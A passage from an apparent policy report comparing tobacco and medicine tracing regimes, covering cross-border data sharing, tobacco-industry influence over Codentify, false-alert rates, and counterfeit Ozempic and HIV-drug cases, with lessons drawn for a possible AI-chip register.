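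The secretariat does not appear to have published any usage figures since that meeting. By September 2026, the treaty had 73 members, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus customs official leads global fight against illicit tobacco trade* (2026). Eliza Fantidou, the Cypriot customs officer who chairs their meetings, told them, "we must ensure that we use those tools". The WHO FCTC working group had suggested considering an upgrade only after the treaty had at least 80 to 120 members, or after 50 to 70 percent of the parent convention's members had joined.

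Slow registration limits the service disproportionately because both countries in an exchange have to be ready. The country that asks needs officials with access, and the country that answers also needs a working tracing system. In 2023, 35 parties told the Convention Secretariat that they had set up such a system. If 36 of today's 73 members, about half, were fully ready, both countries would be ready in only 630 of the 2,628 possible pairs, or 24 percent.

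### How much do countries share in other ways?

Customs and police forces exchanged information about smuggling long before the focal point existed. The WHO FCTC Secretariat also asked about these exchanges in 2025, and the 46 countries that reported gave these answers.

| Has the country done this with other countries? | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up ways for its customs, police or other agencies to cooperate | 72% | 19% | 9% |
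| Shared enforcement information about illicit tobacco | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Given or offered administrative assistance, for example between customs services | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Worked together on criminal investigations | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Given or offered legal assistance for prosecutions and court cases | 22% | 52% | 26% |

The 41 percent that had shared enforcement information amounts to about 19 countries. This figure is a poor measure of how many shared tracing data, because enforcement information also includes details of seizures and smuggling methods. Some countries that answered "no" may have had no case involving another member, rather than refusing to share. Still, 72 percent had set up ways to cooperate and only a third had worked with another country on an investigation, so many of these arrangements seem to get little use.

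In the 2023 reports, 17 parties, or 27 percent, had exchanged enforcement information in the previous two years, according to the Convention Secretariat's *International cooperation under the Protocol* (2025). The reported share has since risen to 41 percent, but the questionnaire also changed, so the increase may not be real. So few countries gave details of their seizures in 2023 that the secretariat could not identify any pattern in the products or smuggling methods. Several governments put cooperation on the agenda for November 2025, partly because reported cooperation remained low. The Meeting of the Parties then adopted *Assistance and cooperation* (2025), a decision on strengthening cooperation in investigations.

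### Reasons for withholding data

A government may have good reasons to refuse a request for tracing data, such as protecting the trade secrets it can contain. A full tobacco record includes the first customer's name, the invoice and the payment records, so a competitor who obtained it could learn who buys from the manufacturer and at what price. Medicine wholesalers have similar worries. A register of AI chips could be at least as sensitive, because it might show how much computing power each company was buying and where. The risk is greater if the government requesting the data owns a company in the same trade.

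Some of the records are personal data. A cigarette distributor can be a one-person business whose invoices and addresses are information about an individual. The tobacco treaty has a separate article on protecting personal data and makes all exchanges "subject to domestic law regarding confidentiality and privacy", as the WHO FCTC working group noted. A country whose law forbids officials to disclose tax records can therefore refuse to send them without necessarily breaking the treaty.

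A country that sends data also has to trust the country that receives them. In 2025, 52 percent of reporting countries told the WHO FCTC Secretariat that they had laws to protect confidential information exchanged with other countries, 17 percent said they had none, and 31 percent did not answer. If a country without such a law asks for a customer's name, the sender can't be sure who else will see it. Encryption doesn't solve this because it protects a message only until the recipient opens it.

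The treaty requires countries to protect the information "as mutually agreed". Negotiating separate terms between every pair of members would require 2,628 agreements. A single set of terms for all members would be far simpler, but the strictest country might insist on conditions that others could not meet.

Investigators also have reason to be secretive, because a request reveals which shipment they are interested in. If a corrupt official in the other country warns the smuggler, the smuggler can move the rest of his stock. An officer may therefore prefer to call a colleague she knows abroad rather than send a message to whoever has access to the focal point.

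These objections are much stronger for some data than for others. A country reveals little by confirming the factory or date of manufacture to a customs officer holding the pack, because the marking already contains that information. Customer, invoice and payment records are much more sensitive.

### Would a different design help?

Common standards make records easier to combine, but they do not remove the reasons for withholding them or guarantee access to them. The EU medicines system has a harmonized code, one hub and one regulation, yet national authorities still cannot immediately follow an audit trail across a border.

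Standard forms can at least limit what a country has to disclose. The WHO FCTC working group suggested adding tick boxes to the focal point so that officers could request only the data they need. An officer who only wants to know whether a code is valid would not have to ask for the customer's name. The group also proposed an optional template to make replies easier to understand.

A central database like the EU's for tobacco would help investigators most. It can also catch some errors as they arrive, such as duplicate codes, but not a mistake like the swapped medicine bottle, where both codes are valid.

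A central database is risky because it puts every company's customer records in one place. Officials could misuse their access, and a single breach could expose the whole trade's records. EU countries can manage these risks under a shared regulation that determines who may see the data. The tobacco treaty leaves confidentiality largely to national law, so its members would find it harder to agree on a shared database. The working group concluded that the focal point did not need a shared database.

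Query-only access best addresses the objections because each country keeps its own data, knows who is asking and can check its own law before it replies. But every answer depends on someone being available and willing to reply, even in the most automated version the working group described.

Queries also help only officers who already suspect something. If customs services in two countries each find a pack with the same code, neither will know about the other's pack unless both ask the country that issued the code and someone there notices the match. A small central index could reveal copied codes without naming any company by storing only the codes that officers have looked up and the countries where they found them.

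Countries could also answer less sensitive questions automatically, such as whether a code is valid and where the pack was meant to go, and require an official to review requests for information about customers and payments. That would speed up the search for fakes. But in a diversion case, investigators mainly need to know who bought the goods, and they would still have to wait for another government to decide whether to tell them.

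## Should the industry or an independent body control the codes and records?

The three regimes put different parties in charge. American drug companies create the codes on their own packages and store their own sales records, which the FDA may ask to see. In the EU medicines system, makers also create the codes, but non-profit organizations representing makers, wholesalers and pharmacies run the databases. Under the tobacco treaty, each government must control its own tracing system, and its duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) attributes this rule to overwhelming evidence that the big cigarette companies had taken part in smuggling.

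### Why the treaty keeps the companies out

Thirty years ago, most cigarette smuggling involved whole containers. Exporters lawfully shipped untaxed cigarettes to countries that had no market for them, where the cigarettes disappeared into the black market (Joossens and Roman, 2025, *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*). Gilmore and her co-authors cite one estimate that a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the black market in the 1990s.

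A cigarette maker can gain from smuggling. The distributor pays it for the cigarettes whether or not they are smuggled afterward. Untaxed cigarettes are cheaper, so people smoke more of them. Smuggling can also get a brand into a country that blocks imports, and it gives the company an argument against tobacco taxes. *Global health 2050* reports that tobacco companies organized smuggling from the United States into Canada in the mid-1990s, and that Canada lowered its tobacco taxes for a time.

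An affiliate of RJ Reynolds pleaded guilty in an American smuggling case in December 1998, and Canada's four major tobacco companies pleaded guilty between 2008 and 2010, with combined fines of C$1.7 billion. The EU sued in New York in 2000, settled with Philip Morris International (PMI) in 2004, and reached agreements with Japan Tobacco International (JTI), British American Tobacco (BAT) and Imperial Tobacco by 2010. In these agreements, the four companies promised to pay $1.9 billion in total, to pay more whenever officials seized large quantities of their cigarettes, and to mark their products with trackable codes.

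### Codentify

The companies developed Codentify to meet that last obligation, according to *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements*. PMI filed the patent three months after its settlement. On the packing line, Codentify printed the production details and a 12-character code on each pack. It derived the code from those details using an encrypted digital signature. Such a code can help show that a pack is genuine, but it can't show whether the company reported every pack it made. Codentify also had no physical security feature, such as the hologram on a tax stamp.

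In late 2010, while governments were negotiating the treaty, PMI licensed Codentify to its three main competitors for free. The four companies then promoted Codentify to governments as an alternative to tax stamps. In leaked documents that Gilmore and colleagues analyzed, the companies stressed that governments should be told an "independent reputable organization" would run the system, though the companies had already picked two candidates. In 2011 they founded the Digital Coding and Tracking Association, which promised "Full Government control" in a brochure that didn't mention that the tobacco industry had developed the product. In 2012, PMI gave Interpol €15 million to work with the association.

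BAT did not bid in Kenya's 2012 tender for a tracing system, but it supported a Danish company, FractureCode. BAT's emails indicate that it bought the tender documents for FractureCode, found it a consultant and drafted a protest letter for it to send to the tax authority. A BAT manager wrote that without such a third party, the company would have much less chance of stopping a rival supplier, SICPA, from winning. SICPA won the tender. Government figures show that legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose 49 percent between 2013 and 2015 and tobacco tax revenue rose 20 percent. The researchers cite these increases in favor of independent systems, but this is a before-and-after comparison in a single country, and other things may also have changed.

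In June 2016 the association sold Codentify to Inexto, a company only weeks old, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years at PMI, and he and two other senior staff were among Codentify's inventors. *Tracking and tracing the tobacco industry*, by Gallagher, Gilmore and Eads, examines minutes from October and November 2017 showing that senior managers of all four tobacco companies were still meeting Inexto every month. One set of minutes includes the line "further clarity is needed on how revenue independence will be achieved".

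Gilmore and her co-authors conclude that governments should assume tobacco companies are still involved in any system based on Codentify, since officials would otherwise have to keep searching patent registers and investigating suppliers' income. Because the researchers relied on leaked and public documents and could not see the contracts between the companies, their evidence that the industry wanted control is stronger than their evidence of how it would have used that control.

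### The industry's reply

In 2014, the companies said that Codentify worked perfectly well and that they did not want to add costly outside systems to their operations, Lincoln Daily News reported. After the sale, PMI called Inexto fully independent, and in June 2018 it told the Guardian it had assigned all the Codentify trademarks to Inexto. A JTI vice-president said a specialized technology company was better placed to develop the system.

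Inexto's managing director, Philippe Chatelain, conceded that Codentify was "maybe not compliant" with the rules on independence, according to Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry. But he was "100 percent sure" that Inexto met the EU's requirements, because governments would control the machine. If a government really runs the software on its own computers and can inspect how it works, it matters less who wrote it. A tax office without its own programmers, however, would have to call Inexto for every repair and update.

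The companies can also point out that they are victims of counterfeiting. A 2018 review by Gilmore and her co-authors found that roughly 60 to 70 percent of illicit cigarettes were the big companies' own products, and that in most of the data only 5 to 8 percent were counterfeits. According to Ward's *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, KPMG's 2025 report for Philip Morris put counterfeits at 44 percent of the EU's illicit cigarettes. Philip Morris benefits from a study that makes it look like a victim, but if the figure is even roughly right, cigarette makers now have a strong interest in catching fakes, even if they still profit from genuine packs that reach smugglers.

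### How much does the EU leave to tobacco companies?

EU law keeps tobacco companies from creating the codes, which come from an independent issuer in each country. In a 2015 consultation, however, the four companies had all named GS1 as their preferred standards body, and under GS1's standards the brand owner generates the codes. Inexto worked on a proposal along these lines, but in November 2017 the European Commission ruled it out because it would not make the system fully independent of the industry.

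The companies have more influence over data storage and auditing. Each manufacturer chooses and pays the firm that stores its data, and proposes and pays the auditor who checks that firm, although the Commission must approve both. To count as independent, a firm must at first earn less than 10 percent of its worldwide turnover from the tobacco sector, and less than 20 percent in later years. Under the initial limit, a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could earn almost €1 billion from tobacco and still pass. The firm's directors must also not have held a role in a tobacco company in the past five years.

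Gallagher and colleagues found that seven of the eight storage providers the Commission had approved already had business links with the industry. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because four of the seven are subsidiaries of one company, Atos. Four of the five corporate groups that own the eight providers had links. Some of these links were close. Atos had helped develop Codentify, and Movilizer had built a compatible system for BAT. IBM's link was looser, since it had mainly contributed to a PMI research program and advertised its own tracing system to tobacco companies. The study does not show that any provider tampered with data.

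In August 2019 the Framework Convention Alliance, a confederation of groups that support the tobacco convention, questioned whether the EU system complied with the treaty. The Commission replied that it "fully complies", according to Gallagher (2021). Tobacco Asia reported that a spokesperson had earlier told critics that the authorities, not the industry, were in control. The Commission's case is fairly strong for stored data, because the secondary repository holds a copy of everything, and officials would still have that copy if a manufacturer's contractor deleted a record. The copy would not protect them if a factory sent a false report.

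Some critics have interests of their own. ITSA, a trade association for the tax stamp industry, took the Commission to court over the rules and still wants governments to take over key tasks. It also wants tracing codes combined with secure physical markings, which its industry sells. Smoke Free Partnership, the health group where Joossens and Roman work, also wants complete independence from tobacco companies. The Commission should propose a revised law by the end of 2026, according to Ward.

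Joossens had been more willing to compromise in 2018, when some members of the European Parliament threatened to veto the rules. *EU is setting up a system to track tobacco products* (Teffer, 2018) reports that he urged them to accept the draft because no system would be immune to industry influence. Keeping the industry out of a database achieves little if officials don't use it, and by 2025 Joossens had turned to that problem. The system had been running for six years, and he and Roman could find no report showing whether investigators used its data.

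### How the medicine trade runs its own system

The European Medicines Verification Organisation runs the EU's central medicines hub, and similar non-profit bodies run the national repositories. Makers, wholesalers and pharmacies have representatives on their boards, and national authorities supervise them.

The European Commission's 2024 review found that board members sometimes disagreed so much that the organizations struggled to make strategic decisions. The members had also clashed over how to use the system's data. Their interests differ in the dispute over shortages, where makers would like to use the data to monitor supplies and pharmacists object. Even when the members agree, the software contracts can slow them down.

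False alerts are a good test of this arrangement because everyone involved wants fewer of them. The members set a target alert rate of less than 0.05 percent. The rate had improved noticeably since the start, but in March 2024 it was still between 0.16 and 1.17 percent in seven countries. Given that shared interest, slow decisions, weak contracts and ordinary technical trouble explain the delay better than bad faith does.

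A government agency might decide faster, but it would probably also have to hire software companies. The divided boards also have the advantage that makers, who pay for the system, must share control with wholesalers and pharmacists who would notice and object if the makers tried to run it for their own benefit.

### When does the operator gain from a breach?

A firm may be trustworthy about one kind of breach but not another. The first step in judging this is to estimate the firm's net gain from the breach, which is what it would earn minus the profit on any lawful sales it would lose and the fine it would expect to pay (the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught). If the net gain is negative, the firm wants the system to catch the breach. If it is positive, the next step is to check whether the firm's role in the system would let it hide the breach, and whether anyone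 else has a record that would expose it.

Suppose a criminal sells 1,000 fake packs of a medicine. The real maker earns nothing from them and may lose patients' trust and up to 1,000 sales. Fakes hurt the maker even without a fine, so it is reasonable to let medicine makers create codes and help run the database. Their interest in stopping diversion is weaker, because they have usually been paid before a genuine bottle is diverted. A wholesaler that knowingly buys stolen medicine at a discount gains from it, though in the United States the supposed seller's records can expose the wholesaler.

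The cigarette distributor in the earlier example orders 60 million packs for a country where smokers buy only 20 million a year. Suppose the maker earns 30 cents on each pack, and smugglers take the extra 40 million abroad, where they replace 10 million packs that the maker would have sold legally. The maker gains 30 cents on 30 million packs, or $9 million. If it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $90 million to make the order unprofitable.

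Penalties have sometimes been tiny. In 2014 the British tax authority fined BAT £650,000 for oversupplying Belgium, and the fine later fell to £10,000. Gilmore and colleagues report that the four companies' payments for seized cigarettes between 2006 and 2012 covered only 0.08 percent of the tax that EU governments lost to smuggling. This suggests that the payments were too small to deter the companies, although the comparison is inexact because lost tax is not the same as company profit.

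On this test, sellers of AI chips resemble cigarette makers, because a seller receives the full price for a genuine accelerator wherever it ends up. When export controls close off a market, diversion can bring the company sales it could not otherwise have made. The resemblance is weaker when demand exceeds supply. If a chipmaker can lawfully sell everything it produces, each diverted chip merely replaces a lawful sale, and the chipmaker gains nothing. But a register has to work in a slump too. Resellers have a stronger motive in any market, because a buyer who cannot purchase chips lawfully will often pay more.

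A motive does not prove that any chip company has knowingly supplied smugglers. The tobacco rule followed guilty pleas and years of incriminating documents. Banning chip companies from every part of a register would need more justification than a possible conflict of interest. It would be enough to keep them out of the tasks that would let them hide a diversion.

### Dividing up the work

Creating codes, storing data, auditing and paying are separate tasks, and a government can assign each one to someone different.

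| Task | US medicines | EU medicines | EU tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating codes | Makers | Makers | An independent issuer in each country |
| Storing data | Each company keeps its own | Non-profit bodies of supply-chain firms | Contractors the makers choose, with a full copy for officials |
| Auditing | FDA can request records | National authorities supervise | Auditors the makers propose and the Commission approves |
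| Paying | Each company pays for its own system | Companies with the marketing rights | Makers and importers |

If a cigarette factory created its own codes, it could make 10 million packs and report 8 million, and officials would have no independent number to check the report against. An outside issuer knows how many codes the factory ordered. Medicine makers have much less reason to under-report, because a pack whose code is missing from the database sets off an alert at the pharmacy. The company that designs and sells an AI accelerator usually has another company manufacture the chip, and the factory burns in the identifier. An authority could therefore compare the seller's reports with the factory's count, although the factory depends on the seller for business.

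Whoever stores the data could delete or delay an embarrassing record. A second copy under official control is a good defense against this, and it lets companies keep their own working databases.

Charging the industry is reasonable as long as the companies that pay do not also choose the supplier. In the EU tobacco system, a storage contractor that annoys a manufacturer risks losing the contract. The authority could avoid this by charging manufacturers a fixed fee per unit and hiring the contractor itself. Gallagher and colleagues suggest the more modest step of letting governments see the contracts between tobacco companies and their suppliers.

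Conflicts of interest do the most damage in auditing. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose the client, even if the Commission has approved the auditor. The risk would be greater with AI chips, because only a physical inspection can expose a false sale that an accomplice has confirmed. The authority should therefore choose the inspectors, even if the industry pays them.

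## Have the regimes caught counterfeits and smuggling?

The medicine regimes have exposed some fakes, but confirmed cases are few. In the largest American case, a patient noticed the problem before anyone checked the records. There is little evidence of how much tracing has helped catch or prevent tobacco smuggling.

### The European count

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) knows of 30 potential cases of falsification between 2011 and 2016 and 11 confirmed cases from 2019 to mid-2024, according to the European Commission's 2024 review. These figures average five a year and two a year, but they are not directly comparable because investigation may show that a potential case is only a printing error or a damaged box. National authorities did not monitor falsification consistently before the new rules, and EMA did not keep its records of fakes separate from those of other problems, such as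 thefts. Neither figure covers 2017 or 2018.

Both figures also leave out most national cases, because EMA coordinates information only on medicines that the EU authorizes centrally. Each country investigates cases involving other medicines itself. The Commission therefore considers it impossible to draw clear conclusions about trends, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in its summary of "substantial and steady progress in detecting falsified medicines".

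Germany's numbers are small too. *Faktenblatt Arzneimittelfälschungen*, a fact sheet from the German pharmacists' federation ABDA, lists 15 reports of suspected tampering or falsification to the profession's drug commission in 2023 and 10 in 2024, a drop that could easily be chance.

The number of cases is also a poor measure of how many fakes the scans stopped, because one case may involve a single pack or several thousand.

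### How many alerts are real?

A pharmacist who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is that the pack is fake. Across the whole system, that is the number of alerts that fakes set off divided by the number of all alerts:

**share of alerts that are real = F ÷ (r × N)**

Here F is the number of alerts from falsified packs in a year, r is the alert rate and N is the number of scans.

The target for r is below 0.05 percent, and Queirós reports an actual rate of 0.08 percent for December 2025. Her slides do not define the rate. *Falsified Medicines Directive* (2023), from Ireland's pharmacy regulator, PSI, defines the Irish rate as the number of alerts that pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers generate as a percentage of all their scans. It excludes alerts from manufacturers' own transactions and alerts that Irish packs set off abroad. If the European rate is calculated the same way, it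 is a percentage of scans, not packs, and a pack may be scanned several times.

Queirós puts the system's traffic at about 14 billion transactions a year, some of which may not be scans by these users. A statement in the Irish parliament's records (Oireachtas, 2022) reports 2.5 billion verification and decommissioning transactions a quarter, or 10 billion a year. At an alert rate of 0.08 percent, the system would produce between 8 million and 11.2 million alerts a year.

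F is the hardest number to find. Eleven confirmed cases in about five and a half years is two a year. If each case sets off 100 alerts, there are 200 real alerts a year. With 14 billion scans producing 11.2 million alerts, about one alert in 56,000 is real. The table shows how this result changes with the alert rate.

| Alert rate | Alerts a year | Real alerts, if there are 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
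| 0.18% (January 2023, calculated from Queirós's figures) | 25 million | 1 in 127,000 |
| 0.08% (December 2025) | 11.2 million | 1 in 56,000 |
| 0.05% (target ceiling) | 7 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| 0.01% (Finland's rate in 2025) | 1.4 million | 1 in 7,000 |

The assumption of 100 alerts per case could be far off, and the case count omits nationally authorized medicines. But even if there were ten times as many cases and each set off 1,000 alerts, only one alert in 560 would be real at the December 2025 rate. Almost all alerts are false because fakes are so rare among the packs pharmacies scan.

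Better data and scanning can greatly reduce the burden of alerts, as they have in Finland. The Finnish verification organization, Fimvo (2026), reported a record low of one alert per 10,000 verifications in 2025. Finnish users verify about 450,000 packs on a typical weekday, so they get about 45 alerts, compared with more than 800 at the January 2023 rate.

Queirós counts more than 145,000 connected users. If the 11.2 million alerts were spread evenly, each user would see about 77 a year, but a real one only once in 725 years. Pharmacists therefore learn from experience to treat every alert, even a real one, as a mistake.

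Ireland has dealt with this by barring pharmacists from supplying a pack that triggers an alert until someone has found the cause and ruled out falsification. The rule has applied since a "use and learn" phase ended in May 2022. It protects patients even when pharmacists expect every alert to be false, but it delays many genuine medicines.

The low share means that investigators must sort through many false alerts to find each real one, not that the system misses fakes. Software can do much of that sorting by setting aside alerts with a known technical cause, such as a batch whose codes the maker forgot to upload. If it correctly set aside 99.9 percent of the 11.2 million alerts, about 11,200 would remain, which investigators could reasonably check in full. One in 56 of those would be real.

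### Fake Ozempic in Europe, 2023

In October 2023, regulators warned of fake pens of Ozempic, a diabetes medicine that many people take to lose weight. Demand had caused a shortage, so counterfeiters had a market and wholesalers had a reason to consider offers from unfamiliar sellers.

According to EMA, the fakes had German labels, came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany, and carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When firms scanned them, the serial numbers showed up as inactive, which alerted the firms that the packs might be fake. EMA did not explain why the codes were inactive, but pharmacies deactivate a pack's code when they dispense it, so the counterfeiters may have copied used cartons.

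Checking batch numbers would not have been enough. ECA Academy's *Ozempic Falsifications* reported that the German regulator, BfArM, had found fakes carrying one of two genuine batch numbers. PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic 1 mg*, an article on a German website for pharmacy staff, lists one serial number for each batch. If the counterfeiters reused a serial number on many packs, they made the mistake that the system handles best.

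However, the code exposed the fakes only after the packs had passed through wholesalers in Austria and Germany. Regulators there cited those firms for failing to follow required procedures, including security measures. Some packs had reached Britain. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), a notice from the British medicines regulator, described the Austrian and German sellers as legitimate suppliers. It reported that a recall had accounted for every affected pen and that none had reached British patients.

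Several patients in Austria needed hospital treatment after using suspected counterfeit Ozempic, according to *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023) from BASG, the Austrian regulator. The reported effects, low blood sugar and seizures, suggested that the pens contained insulin. An official laboratory tested suspected batches and found a type of insulin instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active ingredient, according to EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*. The fake pen also looked very much like a common insulin pen, so the counterfeiters may have just relabeled insulin.

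Austrian police found that the affected batch had come from a physician, who had probably obtained the pens somewhere other than a pharmacy. A pharmacist's scan could not protect those patients. Inspecting the box would not have helped much either, because BASG considered it difficult or impossible to tell from the real one. The pen inside was easier to recognize as fake, because it was a darker blue and had a transparent window where the original has a gray surround.

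For a time, BfArM advised German pharmacists to open Ozempic boxes and look at the pens. It dropped this advice after several months without further signs of fakes in Germany's legal supply chain, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic-Fälschung*. The agency said that no more packs with the known false serial number had turned up, nor any fakes with other numbers.

EMA and BASG both said there was no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed the fakes. But in a November letter to health professionals, BASG (2023) wrote that people had obtained fake Novo Nordisk products from pharmacies, hospital pharmacies and online pharmacies as well as through illegal channels. The letter may have been describing other countries, but it raises some doubt about whether the scans kept every fake from patients at legal pharmacies.

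### Fake Ozempic in the United States

More is known about the quantity of fakes in the American cases. In December 2023, the FDA announced that it had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic from the legitimate supply chain. The needles were fake too, so nobody could be sure they were sterile.

NewsNation's *FDA warns of fake Ozempic in US drug supply chain* reported that FDA told pharmacies and patients to look for one lot number and one serial number. If thousands of boxes shared that serial number, anyone comparing two of them could have seen that something was wrong. But American pharmacists do not have to scan packages at the counter, and FDA was not yet enforcing the rules on package-level records. A wholesaler that recorded only lot numbers would have seen nothing odd about a large delivery from one lot.

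The next warning came from the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, which told FDA on April 3, 2025, of several hundred counterfeit units in the supply chain (FDA 2025). FDA seized them on April 9. It knew of six reports of side effects involving the same lot, but none appeared to come from the counterfeits.

On December 5, 2025, FDA (2025) announced another seizure, of dozens of units. The fakes carried an authentic lot number, so people had to recognize them by the layout of the label. On the fakes, "EXP/LOT" was to the left of the date and lot number, while on genuine pens it was above them (Partnership for Safe Medicines, *FDA Alert*, 2025).

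Large pharmacies had lost their exemption from package-level tracing only eight days earlier. The fakes could have entered the supply chain well before that, so the seizure is not a fair test of the completed system.

Comparing the two regions suggests that checking codes helps. Counterfeiters targeted the same medicine in both regions in the same year. Most of the known fakes in Europe's legal supply chain got no further than wholesalers, where scans exposed them. In the United States, thousands of fakes were in the legal chain by the time the FDA issued its warning. But regulators did not publish a comparable total for Europe. American demand and prices may also have attracted more counterfeiters, so codes may not explain all of the difference.

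### HIV medicines with false papers

In August 2020, a customer told a pharmacy in Brawley, California, that a bottle of the HIV medicine Biktarvy contained Tylenol. The pharmacy replaced the medicine and told the manufacturer, Gilead, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland.

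Gilead sued Safe Chain and many others, alleging that a network of 140 companies and individuals had sold pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth more than $250 million (Partnership for Safe Medicines, *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies*, 2022). The Partnership, which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, describes the goods as secondhand medicine with fake pedigrees, or records of earlier sales.

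The sellers had forged the paperwork, so it did not stop the bottles. In a court declaration, Gilead Sciences (2021) named five companies that the false pedigrees listed as Safe Chain's suppliers. None had ever been an authorized Gilead distributor, and neither had Safe Chain. A pharmacist could have discovered this by checking Gilead's list of authorized distributors, but the Drug Supply Chain Security Act did not require her to. The Act requires a wholesaler to have a license, not the manufacturer's approval.

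Checking the list would not have exposed every forgery. In July 2021, Gilead found that a pharmacy in Tyler, Texas, had bought Biktarvy from another wholesaler, Scripts. The papers traced the bottles to AmerisourceBergen, an authorized distributor, but Gilead said the papers were fake. To find that out, a buyer would have had to ask AmerisourceBergen whether it had sold those particular bottles.

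Scripts argued in court that its bottles were "gray market goods", not counterfeits, because the pedigrees accompanied genuine Gilead medicine. It also argued that only FDA could decide disputes over suspect pedigrees. The judge rejected both arguments and agreed with Gilead that the false pedigrees made the bottles materially different from genuine ones, according to IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023). The case comes close to the EU's definition of a falsified medicine, which includes a genuine product with a false history.

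A later ruling also treated the false pedigrees that had helped sell the medicine as a sign of counterfeiting, which helped Gilead's effort to recover its money, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The court refused to limit a freeze on one defendant's assets to $22 million, because Gilead had linked more than $37 million to him.

Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies* lists some of the outcomes. A Miami man it calls a kingpin received 15 years in prison in June 2023, and another man received four years and three months that December. Safe Chain, which had denied Gilead's allegations, settled for $2.7 million in February 2024. The settlement equaled about 1 percent of the alleged value of all the bottles, though Safe Chain was only one of many defendants.

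Companies at the time traced medicines only by lot. Simply checking a bottle's serial number with Gilead probably would not have exposed the scheme, because a secondhand bottle still has a genuine code and American pharmacists do not mark codes as used. In the EU, the first pharmacist would have marked the code, so the second pharmacist's scan would have failed.

Records of each package would give an American investigator another way to find the fraud. She might trace a bottle forward from Gilead through an authorized distributor to a pharmacy in Florida, then trace the same bottle back from Texas to an unknown wholesaler. At least one of those trails would have to be incomplete or false. But someone would still have to start the trace, and in California that took a patient noticing that the pills were wrong.

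Stolen medicines raise the same problem. The European Commission describes a colon-cancer medicine that thieves took from hospitals. Criminals tampered with it and gave it false credentials, and wholesalers, some of them authorized, then distributed it. Hospitals can guard against this by decommissioning packs on delivery, so that any stolen pack fails its next scan. If they wait until they open a pack, the code on a stolen, unopened pack will still work.

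### Has tracing reduced cigarette smuggling?

Seizure counts are a poor measure of how well tobacco tracing works, because they may rise either when customs officers get better at finding smuggled cigarettes or when smugglers move more of them. A better measure is the illicit share, the percentage of cigarettes smoked that are illicit.

Official sales figures alone can't easily show whether the illicit share of a market has fallen. Suppose people in a country smoke 80 million legal packs and 20 million illicit ones, so the illicit share is 20 percent. After the government introduces tracing, legal sales rise to 85 million. If 5 million packs moved from the black market to the legal one, the illicit share has fallen to 15 percent. If people are smoking more, the black market may still be 20 million packs, or about 19 percent of the total. Researchers need an independent estimate of illicit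 sales, for example from discarded packs they collect in the street or from packs smokers show them.

The Kenyan sales and tax figures that Gilmore and colleagues cite are weak evidence that tracing reduced smuggling. If tobacco tax revenue grew by 20 percent while legal sales grew by 49 percent, the average tax on each unit fell by about 19 percent. Lower taxes make legal cigarettes more competitive with smuggled ones, so legal sales could have risen even without tracing. Tax rates may not have fallen, though, since the two figures may cover somewhat different products, or smokers may have switched to brands with lower taxes.

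Kenya told the WHO FCTC Secretariat in 2025 that it had stepped up enforcement through teams from several agencies. Such teams could reduce smuggling even without tracing data. They might also make tracing more useful, because a database helps little unless someone stops trucks and scans packs.

Comparing two countries can separate the effect of tracing from those of taxes and enforcement. Suppose both raise taxes by the same amount and hire more customs officers, but only one introduces tracing. If the illicit share of the market falls from 20 to 14 percent in that country and from 20 to 17 percent in its neighbor, tracing may account for the extra three points. The comparison is convincing only if the two markets were moving in the same direction beforehand. Smugglers might also shift their business to the neighbor, which would make tracing look more effective than it is for the region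 as a whole.

This comparison is hard to make in the EU because all its members started tracing cigarettes under the same law. They extended tracing to other tobacco products in May 2024, so researchers could study cigars or pipe tobacco before and after that date, using cigarettes as the comparison group. But smokers buy much less of these products, so the estimates would be less precise.

Some evidence suggests that counterfeits now make up a larger share of illicit cigarettes. They were a small minority in the 2018 review by Gilmore and her co-authors, but 44 percent of illicit cigarettes in the EU in KPMG's 2025 report for Philip Morris. Hungary and Latvia also told the secretariat that criminal groups were running hidden factories. If both studies are right, diversion may have become harder, and tracing could be one reason. But the studies cover different places and years, and Philip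 Morris benefits from a high estimate of counterfeits. The companies' agreements with the EU, made years before tracing began, may also have made diversion harder.

Tracing would be only a partial success if counterfeits replaced diverted cigarettes. The state loses the same tax on a fake pack as on a smuggled genuine one. And because a hidden factory doesn't order codes or report its sales, tracing can show that its packs are illegal but not where they came from.

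### What investigators say they use

Joossens and Roman found no report showing whether investigators use the EU's tobacco data. At least two governments say their investigators do. Slovakia and Sweden were among those that emphasized data analysis and traceability systems when the WHO FCTC Secretariat asked about their investigative methods. The secretariat's summary does not include the number of cases that resulted.

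More countries described older methods, such as surveillance, informants, phone taps and controlled deliveries, in which police let a shipment continue so they can see who collects it. These methods suit the smuggling the countries reported, in which smugglers hide cigarettes under car seats, in spare tires and inside legal cargo, or declare them as something else. Some countries, including Lithuania and Türkiye, reported newer smuggling methods, such as drones, hot air balloons and fraudulent re-exports.

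Tracing codes can't reveal cigarettes hidden inside a spare tire, so they help only after a customs officer has found the cigarettes. But tracing could provide the first clue to re-export fraud if a shipment that should have left the country never arrived at its destination.

In one of the more serious cases, Nigeria reported that it had investigated British American Tobacco's Nigerian company and its affiliates, found evidence of illicit trade, unlawful competition and obstruction of justice, and imposed a large penalty. Tracing probably contributed little, since Nigeria was among the countries that reported technical and financial obstacles, such as having no working tracing system.

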